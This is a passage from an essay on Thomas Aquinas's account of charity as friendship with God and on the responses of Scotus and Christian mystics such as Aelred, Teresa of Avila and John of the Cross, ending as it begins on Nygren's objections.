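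Aquinas's argument depends on a premise he takes from scripture. It may also look like a play on the word "share". Passengers share a bus by using it together, whereas God shares happiness by giving it, and a gift need not leave giver and receiver with anything in common. If a woman gives her neighbour an old coat, he has the coat and she doesn't. But if she teaches him the piano, they can play duets. God's happiness is more like the ability to play, because it consists in knowing and loving God, and God does not lose it when others begin to enjoy it too. Ordinary friends usually discover that they have something in common, but the Notre Dame notes stress that the initiative in this friendship is entirely God's.

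Aquinas can now answer the objections. People have no dealings with God or the angels in their bodily life, but they do in the life of the mind, imperfectly now and completely in heaven. People who are very fond of a friend will love his children and servants for his sake, even those who hurt or hate them. In the same way, people who love God can love their enemies and sinners, because these too belong to God. Loving sinners is compatible with a friendship based on virtue, which requires only the principal friend, in this case God, to be virtuous.

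### Why the love must be the person's own

In the next article, Aquinas asks whether charity is something created in the soul. Peter Lombard, a twelfth-century bishop of Paris, had written the *Sentences*, the standard theology textbook of Aquinas's time. In it he argued that charity is the Holy Spirit himself, living in the mind. He had support from Augustine, who took the words "God is love" to mean that the love by which people love God is itself God.

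Lombard held that the Holy Spirit produces a person's act of loving directly, but produces acts of faith and hope through a habit, meaning a lasting disposition that belongs to the believer. Aquinas is careful to note that Lombard did not equate the act of loving with the Spirit. Lombard meant to honor charity, but Aquinas thinks this account would undermine it.

His main reason is that love is an act of the will, and a voluntary act has to start inside the person. If the Spirit simply moved the mind, as someone might push a stone, the person would not be loving at all. If the Spirit used the will as a tool, the will would take part in the act, as a pen does in writing, but it could not refuse and so would deserve no credit. Aquinas concludes that when the Spirit moves a person to love, the person's own will must also produce the act.

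Aquinas also argues that people do something well only when it has become natural to them. A beginner whose piano teacher presses his fingers onto the keys produces the right notes, but he isn't playing, and he probably doesn't enjoy it. Loving God as a friend is beyond the natural power of the human will. If God produced the act without changing the will, it would be clumsier and less pleasant than ordinary human acts. But Aquinas thinks no virtue acts as readily or with as much pleasure as charity. He concludes that God must add a lasting disposition to the will, and theologians call this "infusing" charity.

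One objection to calling charity a created disposition is that no created thing could join a finite soul to an infinite God. Aquinas replies, in the Notre Dame notes' translation, that what a form can do depends on the power of whoever instills it. Charity's infinite effect shows God's power, so charity itself can still be a created disposition in a human soul.

Friendship requires two parties. If the only love in the soul were the Holy Spirit, God would be loving himself through a human being. Ibn Arabi's account of Abraham risks the same result, since his Abraham hears with God's own hearing. Aquinas avoids this by insisting that the love God gives becomes the person's own.

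### How charity narrows the distance

Aquinas answers Aristotle's argument about distance in a separate work, a disputed question on charity, which Flannery quotes. Flannery points out that Aquinas could have cited the unequal friendships Aristotle allows. Instead, Aquinas says that charity belongs to a human being because, by participation in grace, he "becomes God" and a son of God, not simply because he is human.

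For Aquinas, to participate in something is to have in a limited and borrowed way what another has fully and of itself. Air participates in the sun's light. It really is bright, but only while the sun shines on it, and it never becomes a sun. Commonweal quotes Aquinas as saying that the charity with which people love their neighbours is "a certain participation in divine charity". According to *A Thomistic Model of Friendship with God as Deification*, this participation creates a limited kind of equality, because God and the believer both love with divine charity, but the believer does so only in the way that a human being can.

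"Equality" seems too strong a word for this, because sunlit air is not the sun's equal. Aristotle was concerned with how far apart two friends are in goodness, and God and Catherine are still infinitely far apart. The Notre Dame notes compare charity to a king deciding to treat a peasant as his friend and child. The notes concede that the comparison is inexact, since the king changes the peasant's standing without giving him a new disposition. But even a new disposition would not make the peasant the king's equal.

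Charity gives Catherine and God the common footing that a teacher and her seven-year-old pupil lack, since Catherine and God both love God above everything else. Aquinas holds that the strength of a person's charity does not depend on natural talents such as intelligence, or even on natural virtue. Maimonides, by contrast, thought that people can love God only as far as they understand him.

### Being glad for God

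Catherine cannot wish God anything he lacks, because he lacks nothing. *A Thomistic Model of Friendship with God as Deification* finds a solution in Aquinas's account of love, in which love takes the form of desire when the loved good is missing and delight when it is present. Catherine can therefore show God goodwill by being glad that he is as good as he is. *Summa theologiae seclections* describes this as celebrating God's existence and goodness, and quotes Aquinas's remark that the first thing one wants for a friend is "that he be and live".

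This is a good answer to the puzzle about goodwill. People still wish a friend well, and are pleased for him, when he has recovered from his illness, married happily and found a job he likes. Joy of this kind can also survive Catherine's own misfortunes, because it depends on how things are with God, not on her circumstances.

But friends also do things for each other, and Catherine's gladness does nothing for God. Aquinas's reply to the objection about enemies suggests that she can instead help the people God loves. Jesus asked the same of Peter when he told him, "Feed my sheep."

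Adams worries about what this means for the people Catherine helps. A friend of his got into trouble at a church school when the teacher asked who loved Jesus with their whole heart. Every other child raised a hand, but she said that part of her heart loved her mother. A priest told her to love her mother "through" Jesus, which made no sense to her, and she soon left the school. The same difficulty arises for Aquinas, because if Catherine loves her neighbour only because of God, she may be using him, as people use wine to get pleasure.

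Aquinas compares loving people because of God to loving someone because of who his father is. Adams sees three possible meanings in this comparison. You may love the son because his father wants you to, or because he reminds you of his father, and in either case the son might feel insulted. The third possibility is that knowing the father has helped you notice what is lovable in the son. Then you love the son for himself, though you might never have done so without knowing his father.

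Adams also denies that charity amounts to being vaguely nice to everyone. He imagines a Christian named Christy who loves Betty, a hardened criminal. Christy does not want Betty to get whatever Betty wants, because Betty's way of life is bad even for Betty. She wants what is truly good for her, which for Aquinas is happiness with God. The only thing Betty needs in order to qualify for this love is the capacity for that happiness, which every rational being has, so no human being has to go unloved. (Animals do not qualify. Commonweal says that on Aquinas's view you can be friends with another person but not with your cat or goldfish.)

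### Secrets and conversation

*A Thomistic Model of Friendship with God as Deification* argues that God is near enough to Catherine for them to share a life, because he causes everything to exist, sees it and can act on it. But God is just as near to a stone in this sense, so sharing a life also requires something like conversation.

Aquinas says more about conversation in the *Summa contra Gentiles*, an earlier work. In Book IV, chapter 21, he says that friends tell each other their secrets. Friendship makes two hearts into one, so what a man tells his friend has not really left his own heart. This is why Jesus could say that he had told his friends everything he heard from the Father, and why it is fitting for the Holy Spirit to reveal God's mysteries to people. In the next chapter, Aquinas says that people, for their part, converse with God by contemplating him, enjoy his presence, and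 turn to him for comfort in times of trouble.

Catherine can tell God no secrets, because he already knows them, but her confidences can still have a point. A husband may be glad to hear his wife say what he guessed weeks ago, because by saying it she shows that she trusts him. It is harder to be sure that Catherine is hearing from God. Most of what he has told his friends reaches her through scripture and the Church, as it does everyone else who reads or listens.

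Aquinas admits that this shared life is incomplete, because people will see God's face only in heaven. For now, the friendship is rather like one between people who write to each other and hope to meet. Aristotle's warning that a long absence can make friends forget their friendship applies here too.

### Wanting what God wants

Friends generally want the same things, and Aquinas calls this agreement concord. In the *Summa contra Gentiles* he uses it to explain why Jesus told his friends to do what he commands. If friends consent to each other's wishes, and God makes his wishes known through his commandments, then keeping the commandments is part of loving him.

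But the commandments do not cover everything. Catherine may be deciding whether to marry or become a nun, when both choices are good and neither is commanded. God's plans may also include an illness that she would do anything to avoid. How can she want what God wants if she doesn't know what it is, or hates it when she finds out?

Aquinas answers in an earlier part of the *Summa Theologiae* (I-II, question 19, article 10) by distinguishing the thing that someone wants from the final good for which he wants it. Someone who wants the same thing as God agrees with him "materially", and someone who wants a thing for the same final good as God agrees with him "formally". In Aquinas's example, a judge wants a thief to die because justice requires it, while the thief's wife wants him to live because his death would be bad for the family. Aquinas thinks both want rightly, provided the wife does not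 put her family's good above the good of all. People must share God's final aim, which is the good of the whole universe, but they need not agree with his particular plans, because, as Aquinas says, "we know not what God wills in particular".

*A Thomistic Model of Friendship with God as Deification* borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Schwartz. During a drought, a woman may believe that God has permitted it for some good, without knowing how a drought could bring that good about. If she is God's friend, she will trust him and accept the drought.

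The example of the thief's wife suggests that a friend of God has more freedom than this. She does not have to want the drought and can pray for rain, as long as she also wants whatever is best in the end. Burkh could therefore have prayed for rain under Aquinas's rules, though perhaps not in the same tone. Aquinas thinks that God may have arranged from the beginning to send the rain in answer to such a prayer, not that the prayer changes God's mind.

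The distinction makes concord with God possible for people who know very little about his plans, but it is still an odd sort of agreement. When a close friend cancels a holiday without saying why, you may well assume that he had a good reason, but you would expect him to explain eventually. Catherine may have to wait until she dies for God's explanation. God also never adjusts his aims to fit hers, though Aquinas would say that God does not need to, because what he wants already includes what is best for her.

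### Who starts the friendship

In the same chapter of the *Summa contra Gentiles*, Aquinas says that God's children obey him as free people, not as slaves. Someone who acts against his will, or only out of fear, acts like a slave. The Holy Spirit makes people love God, so they do what God commands because they want to. This explains how one friend can obey another. Similarly, an employee who loves her work does not feel forced to do it, even though she has a contract.

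If God puts charity in a person, it is hard to explain how that love is free. Commenting on John 15:16, where Jesus tells the disciples that he chose them, Aquinas warns God's friends not to credit themselves for the friendship. According to the Notre Dame notes, he holds that even a person's readiness to receive charity is the Holy Spirit's work. The notes call the relationship between grace and free choice a "thorny question". Dominicans and Jesuits argued over it so fiercely around 1600 that the pope forbade them to call each other's views heretical.

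Al-Ghazali had the same problem, because his God creates a person's wish to love him. Aquinas is in a somewhat better position. He rejected Lombard's theory because it would leave the will unable to act or not act, so he cannot accept that God moves people like puppets, though it is less clear that he has shown how God avoids doing so. In human friendship, too, people do not choose to find someone likeable, but they choose whether to act on the feeling, and they can end the friendship. Aquinas thinks that people can also end their friendship with God, since any grave sin destroys charity. That gives them a real say in whether the friendship lasts, although they did not start it.

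### A friend of God's own making

Many Christian writers describe the effect of grace as deification. They mean that God gives people a share in his own life without making them God by nature. *A Thomistic Model of Friendship with God as Deification* argues that for Aquinas, friendship with God is what deifies a person.

It starts from human friendship. Friends often think about each other and want to know each other better, and each treats what happens to the other as if it had happened to himself. In this sense each lives in the other, and in time they come to think of each other as another self. When God infuses charity, Catherine begins to love God somewhat as he loves himself. She becomes "deiform", meaning that she has something of God's form, as wax takes the shape of a seal without turning into metal.

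One objection to this account is that perhaps God befriends only creatures he has remade to suit himself, and not human beings at all. Flannery concluded that, on Aristotle's terms, a man could become God's friend only by ceasing to be a man. Aquinas says that charity belongs to someone who "becomes God", and in an early work he writes that charity raises people above mere human beings.

In Aquinas's defence, charity is a disposition of the will, so a person who receives it keeps the same human nature. Similarly, if a Frenchwoman marries a Finn and he teaches her Finnish so that she can talk to his family, she gains a new ability and may change a good deal, but she is still the same person.

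God also loves people before they become like him, and his love makes them more like him. Flannery quotes a passage of the *Summa Theologiae* (I-II, question 110, article 1) in which Aquinas says that God, by a special love, draws rational creatures above their natural condition and wants them to have an eternal good, which is himself. The complaint is right only in that the friendship is not mutual until after the change.

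This passage also bears on Aristotle's puzzle about losing a friend who becomes a god. God can want a friend to share in his life without losing him, because sharing it brings the friend closer to God. But Aristotle also says that we wish a friend good as the kind of being he is, so Aquinas still has to show that sharing in God's life is good for a human being as a human being.

He tries to show it through his account of peace. A person is at peace only when all her desires point towards one end. Nobody can direct all her desires towards evil, so she can unite them only by directing them towards God. Aquinas thinks that human beings were in this state before they sinned. On this view, deification makes Catherine more fully human because it restores a harmony that God always meant her to have.

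This argument will persuade only those who already believe that people exist for the sake of God. Someone else might say that her desires are perfectly harmonious when she is gardening. But the argument does show that Aquinas can consistently say that charity is beyond the power of human nature and also completes that nature, just as a violin needs a player to be fully what it is.

A deeper form of the complaint is that if God gave Catherine everything he finds lovable in her, he seems to be admiring his own work. For anyone who believes in creation from nothing, however, this was already true before she received grace, since God also gave her a mind, a body and a sense of humour. On a smaller scale, parents give their daughter her life and many of her tastes, and some still find, when she is thirty, that she has become a friend.

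*A Thomistic Model of Friendship with God as Deification* weakens this defence by going too far when it claims that God and Catherine become, in a sense, indistinguishable except for their relationship to each other. Aquinas argued against Lombard that charity is something created in the soul, so Catherine's love remains distinct from God's, however alike the two may be.

### Whether it is still friendship

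In question 23, Aquinas calls charity *amicitia quaedam*, "a certain kind of friendship". He thinks that no word means exactly the same thing when used of God as when used of creatures. But he thinks the two meanings are related, unlike the meanings of "bank" as a building and as a riverside. He calls this use of words analogy.

*A Thomistic Model of Friendship with God as Deification* uses anger to illustrate analogy. If a man smashes a cup against a wall, people rightly judge that he is angry. When God rains fire on Sodom, they call him angry too, because that is how an angry person behaves. But God has no passions, and whatever is going on in him must be very different.

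The example is a poor one for defending friendship with God. If God is a friend only in the sense that he acts as a friend would, Aquinas can claim no more than Maimonides, who said the same about God's mercy, or al-Zamakhshari, who took Abraham's title as a metaphor. But Aquinas treats anger and love differently. In the first part of the *Summa Theologiae* (question 20, article 1), he says that God is called angry only as a figure of speech, because anger involves being upset. Love and joy, he argues, involve no such defect, so God really has them, though without the bodily feelings that accompany them in humans.

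Aquinas also rejects the view that "God is good" means only that God causes good things (I, question 13, article 2). On that view, God would be called good just as vegetables are called healthy because they make people healthy. He thinks that goodness and love are in God first, and more fully than in anyone else, and that the love between human friends is a copy of God's love.

John Duns Scotus (1266–1308), a Scottish Franciscan, did not think analogy was enough by itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scotus* explains that in his view some concepts apply to God and creatures in exactly the same sense. Some of his critics have called this idolatry. But Scotus had a point, because if no part of the meaning of "love" stays the same, it is hard to know what "God loves" means.

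Aquinas's account can meet this worry because Aristotle's main requirements for friendship carry over to friendship with God. God wants good things for Catherine for her own sake, since he needs nothing and can hardly want them for his. She wants good things for him, each of them knows of the other's love (though she has to take his on trust), and they have a happiness in common. The parts of friendship that come from human weakness do not carry over, so God cannot miss Catherine, learn from her or need comfort.

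Charity still counts as friendship by Aristotle's definition, and fits it better than many relationships he called friendships, such as those between business partners. But much of what people value in their friends comes from weaknesses that God does not share. Someone who has sat up all night with a friend after a funeral may feel that a friend who never needs the same in return is missing something.

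### Aristotle or John

Scholars disagree about whether Aquinas owes this account mainly to Aristotle or to the Gospel. Keaty (1998), in *Thomas's authority for identifying charity as friendship*, put the question in his subtitle, "Aristotle or John 15?" *A Thomistic Model of Friendship with God as Deification* calls the *Nicomachean Ethics* Aquinas's main source for describing friendship, but says that his commitment to scripture led him beyond it. Aquinas was commenting on both the *Ethics* and John's Gospel in the same years that he wrote the part of the *Summa* on charity.

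*Vine discourse's impact on Aquinas's account of friendship* argues that scripture comes first among the influences on Aquinas. In the vine discourse, Jesus calls himself a vine and his disciples its branches, and then calls them his friends. Aquinas quotes this speech as his authority for calling charity friendship. *Transforming Friendship* (2020) adds a third influence, the writings of Christian monks, of whom Aelred of Rievaulx is the best known on this subject. It argues that Aquinas developed the monks' ideas and Aristotle's into something new.

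The text of question 23 suggests that Aquinas takes from John the claim that people can be God's friends, and from Aristotle the account of what a friend is. He links the two with Paul's statement that God has called people into fellowship with his Son. Aristotle influences the details throughout, including the example of wine. But Aristotle had said that friendship with a god was impossible, and on this point Aquinas follows John. The *Ethics* alone would have given Aquinas no reason to write the article, though he would probably have reached the same conclusion from the Gospel alone, by a different argument.

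### Scotus and the worth of a friend

Scotus offered an alternative in his *Ordinatio*, a revised version of his Oxford lectures on Lombard's *Sentences*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Duns Scotus* reports that he had begun the revision by June 1300 and was still working on it when he died.

Aristotle thought that the best friends love each other because they are alike in virtue, and Aquinas kept the idea that friends need some likeness. According to *Friend and Hero* (2010), Scotus held that friendship rests mainly on how lovable the friend is, rather than on likeness, and that moral worth makes a friend lovable. He thought that experience shows this. People often love someone for being honest and brave without first checking whether they have those virtues themselves.

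If he is right, much of the disparity problem disappears, at least on the human side. Disparity matters to friendship only if friends have to be alike. If they love each other for their worth, God's being infinitely better than Catherine is the best possible reason for her to love him.

The contrast with Aquinas is real but easy to exaggerate. University of Notre Dame's *Question 27* explains that Aquinas also thought true friends love each other for their virtue. A human being's virtue is added to what he is, since he would still be the same man without it. God's goodness is what God is, so loving him for his goodness is the same as loving him for himself. Aquinas would therefore have agreed that God's worth is the reason to love him, but he thought people also need a likeness to God before they can love him in this way.

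Scotus thought that people could love God above themselves even without grace. *Friend and Hero* explains that, for Scotus, God made the human will free to love things in accordance with reason, and it is reasonable for people to love what is better than themselves more than themselves. Scotus gives the example of a soldier who does not believe that the soul survives death but still risks his life for his country. Since the soldier cannot be hoping for a reward in heaven, he must love the common good more than himself. Scotus concludes that people are capable of such love by nature.

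Aquinas bases friendship with God on the happiness that God shares, and the soldier's love raises the question of whether people would still have a reason to love God if he did not share it. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, Chapter 3, “Eudaemonism,” Section 3.2.2* explains that Scotus distinguished love of God that has nothing to do with his relation to us from love of being united with him. It mentions Moses's offer to be blotted out of God's book. Moses was prepared to give up his own happiness and, it seems, to go on loving God without it.

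Later in his discussion of charity (II-II, question 26, article 13), however, Aquinas writes that if God were not a human being's good, a human being would have no reason to love him. He adds that this supposition is impossible, and in question 23 he says that charity reaches God as he is in himself, not so that we may get something from him. Still, Scotus's answer is more attractive, because a woman who would stop loving her husband if he could no longer make her happy does not love him as well as she might.

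But Scotus's account explains love better than it explains friendship. A person can love someone for her worth without ever meeting her, as subjects can love al-Ghazali's distant king. Scotus partly makes up for this by giving a second reason to love God, which is that God loves people in return and has shown it by creating them, redeeming them and preparing them for happiness. Aquinas starts from the happiness that God shares with people, whereas Scotus puts God's own goodness first and his generosity second.

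Scotus also has an unusual view of what God and his friends share. In a passage that Communio's *The essence and undivided nature of charity by John Duns Scotus* (2009) reproduces, he compares a person who wants God all to himself to a jealous man in love with a woman. Such love is disordered because God is the good of everyone and does not want to be anyone's private property, and it is imperfect because a person who loves someone perfectly wants others to love her too. Scotus's lover of God therefore wants others to love God, whereas Burkh was supposed to take no comfort in anything except God.

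Scotus applied the same idea to God. God loves his own goodness, and because his love is not jealous, he freely chooses to have others love it with him. So he gives them charity. This also suggests what God sees in people, who can join him in loving what he loves without being anywhere near his equals. Two people who admire the same singer often become friends. In this friendship God is also the one admired, but Scotus would say that God is not being vain, because he loves himself for a goodness that would deserve the same love if it belonged to someone else.

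## Christian mystics on love that makes equals

Scotus thought that friends did not have to be alike. Other Christians kept the rule that friends are equals and drew on an old maxim that friendship either finds people equal or makes them so. No Christian theologian would say that God and a human being start out equal, so the mystics had to rely on the idea that friendship makes them equal.

Most writers on friendship meant something modest when they said it makes people equal. In *De Amicitia* (translated by William Falconer in 1923), Cicero says that Scipio never put on airs with friends of lower rank. Scipio even treated his brother, a lesser man, as a superior because he was older. Peter of Blois, a twelfth-century churchman, wrote that loyalty makes no distinction between a rich friend and a beggar, or between a strong friend and a weak one. The Manipulus Project, which traces the sources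 of a medieval collection of quotations, shows that the collection's version has "true friendship" in place of loyalty.

But the beggar is still a beggar afterwards. God could treat people as courteously as Scipio did and remain as far above them as before. Some mystics wanted a love that changed the person who loved.

### Aelred's third friend

Aelred of Rievaulx was an official at the Scottish court before he entered Rievaulx, a Cistercian abbey in Yorkshire. *Phenomenology of Spiritual Friendship and Discourse about God* (2007) dates his entry to about 1134 and his return there as abbot to 1147. In *On Human Friendship*, a translation of the opening of his *Spiritual Friendship*, he recalls that as a schoolboy he liked nothing better than to love and be loved. Cicero's book on friendship gave him a rule for his friendships, but once he was a monk it no longer appealed to him, because Christ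 was not in it. So he wrote his own version for monks as a dialogue. It begins with Aelred telling a monk named Ivo that the two of them are alone, and that he hopes Christ will be a third.

The First Letter of John says that God is love, and Ivo asks whether one could also say that God is friendship. Aelred replies that the phrase is unusual and has no authority in scripture, but he is happy to apply the rest of the verse to friendship, so that whoever "abides in friendship, abides in God, and God in him".

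Church Life Journal's *God Is Friendship Itself* concludes from this reply that God is friendship. *Aelred of Rievaulx, On Spiritual Friendship* (2019) objects that Aelred never commits to this claim, a reading closer to the text. He may have had good reason not to. Elsewhere in the dialogue he distinguishes charity, which Christians owe even to their enemies, from friendship, which they can have only with people they would trust with their secrets. If God were simply friendship, it would be harder to explain why he loves his enemies.

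Aelred thinks human friends are equals from the start. In *A pure and holy love*, an extract that Christian History magazine published in 2019, he says that God made Eve from Adam's side to teach that people stand side by side, with "neither superior nor inferior". He calls this equality a property of friendship.

Friendship between two such people can then lead to friendship with Christ. Aelred describes someone praying to Christ on behalf of a friend. As he prays, his love sometimes passes from the friend to Christ without his noticing, and he begins to taste Christ's sweetness.

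Aelred of Rievaulx calls true friendship its own reward, and he does not want monks to befriend each other merely as a way of reaching Christ. He also thinks that Christ is already present in their friendship, since the affection between friends is a kiss that Christ gives them through each other.

Aelred explains how affection for Christ can grow, but not how it overcomes the inequality between Christ and a monk. His rules for human friendship are hard to apply to friendship with Christ. He advises people to test a possible friend for loyalty, right intention, discretion and patience before confiding in him, but nobody can test Christ this way. The monks' equality with each other also does not make them Christ's equals.

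### The Friends of God on the Rhine

Between about 1339 and 1343, a loose circle of clergy and laypeople calling themselves the Friends of God formed in Basel, Strasbourg and Cologne. Their leading preacher, John Tauler, and the writer Henry Suso were Dominicans and followers of Meister Eckhart, a German mystic of the previous generation. The circle's name had several biblical precedents, including the Letter of James, which calls Abraham the friend of God, and John 15, where Jesus calls his disciples friends.

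Rulman Merswin, a rich Strasbourg banker, gave up business at forty to live a religious life, though he remained a layman and kept his money for religious purposes. He punished his body so harshly that Tauler, his confessor, advised him to stop. Merswin then fell into despair, convinced he was damned, before finally finding peace. He wrote that God would not let him tell anyone about these experiences until a stranger came to him from the Oberland, the Swiss highlands. The stranger was also a layman, and Merswin submitted to his guidance completely. According to tradition, this unnamed "Friend of God from the Oberland" also helped convert Tauler.

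The title "friend of God" gave laypeople a basis for religious authority. Medieval Christians confessed to priests and learned doctrine from them, yet here a layman guides a banker's soul and corrects a famous preacher, with no authority except his closeness to God. Since Jesus had kept nothing from his friends, a friend of God could claim to know God's mind without a theology degree or a bishop's permission. Burkh, whom Moses had to ask for help, had the same kind of standing. This friendship made laypeople the equals of priests, and sometimes their teachers, but it made no one equal to God.

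In 1367 Merswin bought a derelict monastery on an island at Strasbourg, where the Friends of God could study and write. It produced many of the works attributed to the stranger.

The stranger was probably a literary invention, as most scholars have believed since Heinrich Denifle's research in the nineteenth century. The writings seem to come from a single author, usually thought to be Merswin himself, though Karl Rieder argued in 1905 for Merswin's secretary, Nikolaus of Löwen. Some nineteenth-century writers saw the Friends of God as forerunners of the Reformation, but modern historians, including Bernard McGinn, rate the movement much lower. They find its writings derivative and often second-rate, and its influence on German literature small.

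The friend of God was invented, but his story is still good evidence of what people wanted to believe. Whoever made him up expected readers to accept that God might train a layman in private and send him to instruct the clergy. The church was less receptive and condemned the group soon after Merswin died in 1382. Nicholas of Basel, whom an old tradition wrongly identified as this friend of God, was burned for heresy in Vienna in about 1395, though it is unclear whether he ever belonged to the group.

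### Teresa and the hourglass

Teresa of Avila (1515–1582), a Spanish nun who reformed the Carmelite order, thought that anyone who prayed could be God's friend. In *Life of St. Teresa of Jesus*, she defines mental prayer, which needs no set words, as "being on terms of friendship with God" and often talking with him alone, knowing that he loves us.

Teresa admits that God and people are badly matched as friends. A lasting friendship needs the right dispositions on both sides, and God's are perfect while human ones are "vicious, sensual, and thankless". People therefore cannot love God as he loves them, and they find it painful to spend much time with someone so different. She tells them to bear the pain because his friendship is worth having.

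She had borne it herself for most of twenty years. She was sad whenever she entered the chapel, and often thought more about when the hourglass would run out than about anything holy. She would have found almost any penance easier. She compares her prayers in those years to staying in a king's presence while plotting treason that he knows about.

Teresa recommends that people who are nothing like God keep him company for at least two hours a day, even with a thousand distractions. God puts up with them and waits for them to become like him. Aristotle's best friends are already alike in virtue, but Teresa expects the likeness to develop through time spent together. Similarly, a boy who is bored on his first Saturdays in his grandfather's workshop may end up handling wood much as the old man does, because his grandfather let him in before he had any skill.

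Aristotle's proverb about eating salt together fits Teresa's friendship with God better than most others, because she devotes hours to it over many years, including many hours she does not enjoy. But the difference she describes between herself and God is moral. Prayer might cure a person of ingratitude, but it cannot change the fact that she is a creature, so most of the distance between her and God remains even if she follows Teresa's advice.

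Her account of how freely she prayed is also complicated. She begs her readers to pray rather than ordering them to. But she says that she often did violence to herself to make time for God, and then corrects herself: "or rather our Lord Himself did violence to me". She is grateful for it, as people sometimes are to a friend who insisted.

### Love that raises and lowers

John of the Cross (1542–1591), a friar who worked with Teresa on her reform, held a version of the maxim in which love makes the lover equal to whatever he loves. He did not accept that people must always love God less than God loves them.

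John of the Cross first uses the idea that love makes equals as a warning. In the *Ascent of Mount Carmel* (I.4), he says that love not only makes the lover like the thing he loves but also subjects him to it. A person attached to a creature therefore sinks to its level or below it. Since all creatures are nothing compared with God, that person cannot be united with God until he gives up the attachment.

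Aelred's way to God, which begins with fondness for another monk, might be compatible with John's teaching if the monk loves his friend without clinging to him. John does write that anyone who loves something else together with God "makes little account of God", but he objects to craving a thing, not to having it. He says King David was rich and could still call himself poor, because his heart was not set on his riches. Aelred, who wrote of his dead friend Ivo's charming eyes, would have found it hard to love without clinging.

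John of the Cross concludes in *The Spiritual Canticle* that if love of low things drags people down, love of God should raise them. The book is his commentary on his own poem about a bride, who is the soul, and a bridegroom, who is Christ. In stanza 28, he argues that people's works and sufferings give God nothing, because God needs nothing. God wants only to exalt the soul, and he can exalt her no higher than by making her his equal. Since love makes equals, her love is the only thing that pleases him. John calls the result an "equality of friendship" in which God and the soul hold their possessions in common, and he quotes Jesus' words to the disciples in John 15:15.

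On this account, God wants something from people, but for their sake. Similarly, a swimming teacher may badly want a nervous pupil to let go of the rail, though she gains nothing when he does. The soul gives God a chance to be generous, which is a real gift only if God cares whether the soul accepts what he offers.

The rule that love subjects the lover to the beloved should also apply to God, since he loves the soul. John of the Cross comes close to saying so in stanza 27, where he writes that the Father becomes subject to the soul and takes as much trouble over her as if he were her slave and "she his god". With "as if", John describes God behaving like a servant, as Jesus did when he washed his disciples' feet, without claiming that God has lost his rank.

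### Loving as much as one is loved

The boldest passage is in stanza 38, given in full in CCEL's *Stanza XXXVIII*, where the soul aims for "equality in love with God". John says that no lover is content until he feels that he loves as much as he is loved. The soul cannot reach this equality on earth, however close to God she comes, but in heaven she will love God as strongly and perfectly as he loves her.

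Crescas thought that God always loves more than he is loved, and took this as a sign of God's perfection. John thinks that such an imbalance would leave the soul dissatisfied even in heaven. He considers the objection that the soul ought to ask first to see God, since the glory of heaven consists in seeing him. He answers that the understanding receives whereas the will gives, and that a soul in love thinks first of what she can give, with no regard to her own advantage.

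No creature could love as strongly as God by its own efforts, so John says that the soul loves God "with the will and strength of God Himself". The Holy Spirit makes up whatever her love lacks. John compares this to God putting an instrument in her hand, teaching her how to use it, and then playing it with her.

This equality depends on what God gives the soul. Catholic Online, commenting on John's doctrine, says that neither human love alone nor God's love alone could make the two equal, and that God has to supplement the human love with his own. In stanza 33, which Catholic Treasury's *The Spiritual Canticle* reproduces, the soul likewise finds no reason in herself why God should look at her, and credits everything good about her to him.

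But something borrowed or given can still be real. John calls the union a spiritual marriage. Where the law makes all of a couple's property common, a penniless bride owns half the estate from the day of the wedding, and her wealth is real. Unlike a wife, who keeps her half if her husband leaves, the soul would have nothing if God withdrew, because its strength to love is God's own Spirit acting in it.

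John of the Cross also limits what the soul and God have in common. He writes in stanza 39 that souls are "truly gods by participation, equals and companions of God", using "participation" as Aquinas did, to mean a borrowed share. He adds that Christ asked for the saints to be one with the Father through a union of love, not "essentially and naturally" as Christ himself is. The soul therefore equals God in how strongly she loves, and she shares what he enjoys, but she does not become the same kind of being.

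John's account would not have satisfied Aristotle, who expected the lesser friend to love more than he is loved, because John's soul loves God only as much as God loves her. She also remains infinitely below God by her own nature. But if equal love is enough for friendship, John's account allows a creature to be friends with God.

### Whose love is it?

John's solution raises a harder question, because if the soul loves God with God's own will, God may simply be loving himself through her. Aquinas made this objection to Lombard, and Ibn Arabi's account of union raises the same doubt. Some of John's wording gives grounds for it. In stanza 39 he says that the soul understands, knows and loves within the Trinity, then adds "or better that this be done in her".

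Elsewhere, John of the Cross is careful to keep God and the soul distinct. He says in stanza 38 that the soul's will survives in heaven, however closely God's will is joined to it. In stanza 37, quoted by Catholic Treasury, the bride says "we shall enter" the caverns of God's mysteries, rather than "I", because her bridegroom does the work with her. *John of the Cross*, a set of notes on the poem, quotes his *Living Flame*, which compares the soul and the Holy Spirit to the air and fire in a flame. The flame is burning air, and its movements come from the air and the fire together.

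The instrument is a better image for friendship than the flame, which shows that both contribute but not how anyone could tell their contributions apart. Two people playing one piano may keep such good time that a listener cannot tell who struck which note, yet each is playing and either could stop.

In 1329 Pope John XXII condemned a list of propositions from Eckhart's works, including one that we are wholly changed into God, as the bread of the Mass changes into Christ's body. Claiming to be God was blasphemy, and Church authorities also had reason to worry that a person who believed this might think he no longer needed priests or commandments.

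In Spain this suspicion fell on the Illuminists, who sought God through inner prayer and were prosecuted by the Inquisition. *The greatest of all mystical theologians*, an introduction to John's works, describes how his defenders tried to separate him from the Illuminists. Diego de Jesús, the first editor of his collected works, had already tampered with the text. In 1631 another Carmelite, Nicolás de Jesús María, published a defence in Latin that sorted the Illuminists into four classes. People in the last class considered themselves God's instruments, stayed completely passive and said they could not sin, because God alone was working in them.

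John's soul holds an instrument and plays it with God, rather than being the instrument herself, so she remains responsible for what she does. In stanza 27, John does say that a soul united with God does not feel even a first impulse against his will, which sounds uncomfortably like the Illuminists' claim. But a few lines later he says only that such a soul "ordinarily" inclines towards God, which leaves room for her to fail.

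John's critics denounced his books to the Inquisition, which seems to have taken no action. They then attacked a commentary on his teaching, the *Ascent of the Soul to God*, published under the name of the Carmelite José de Jesús María. When the Spanish Inquisition refused to censure it, they appealed to the Inquisition in Rome and then to the pope. He passed the book to the Congregation of the Index, the office that banned books, which praised it warmly. In 1740 the critics tried again in Spain with a list of 165 suspect propositions. The Inquisition condemned the book in 1750, twenty-four years after John was made a saint, for teaching "most perilous in practice".

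## Modern arguments against friendship with God and the replies

### Nygren and love without a reason

The Inquisition's censors feared that mystics claimed too much for the soul. Anders Nygren, a Swedish Lutheran theologian who published *Agape and Eros* in the 1930s, rejected friendship with God because he thought it misdescribed God's love. He used *agape*, a New Testament word for love, to mean God's love for people, and contrasted it with *eros*, which seeks something because it is good to have. *Philia and Social Ethics* (Cowley, 2009) quotes his description of agape as spontaneous, "groundless" and "indifferent to value", meaning that God loves people regardless of their goodness or sins.

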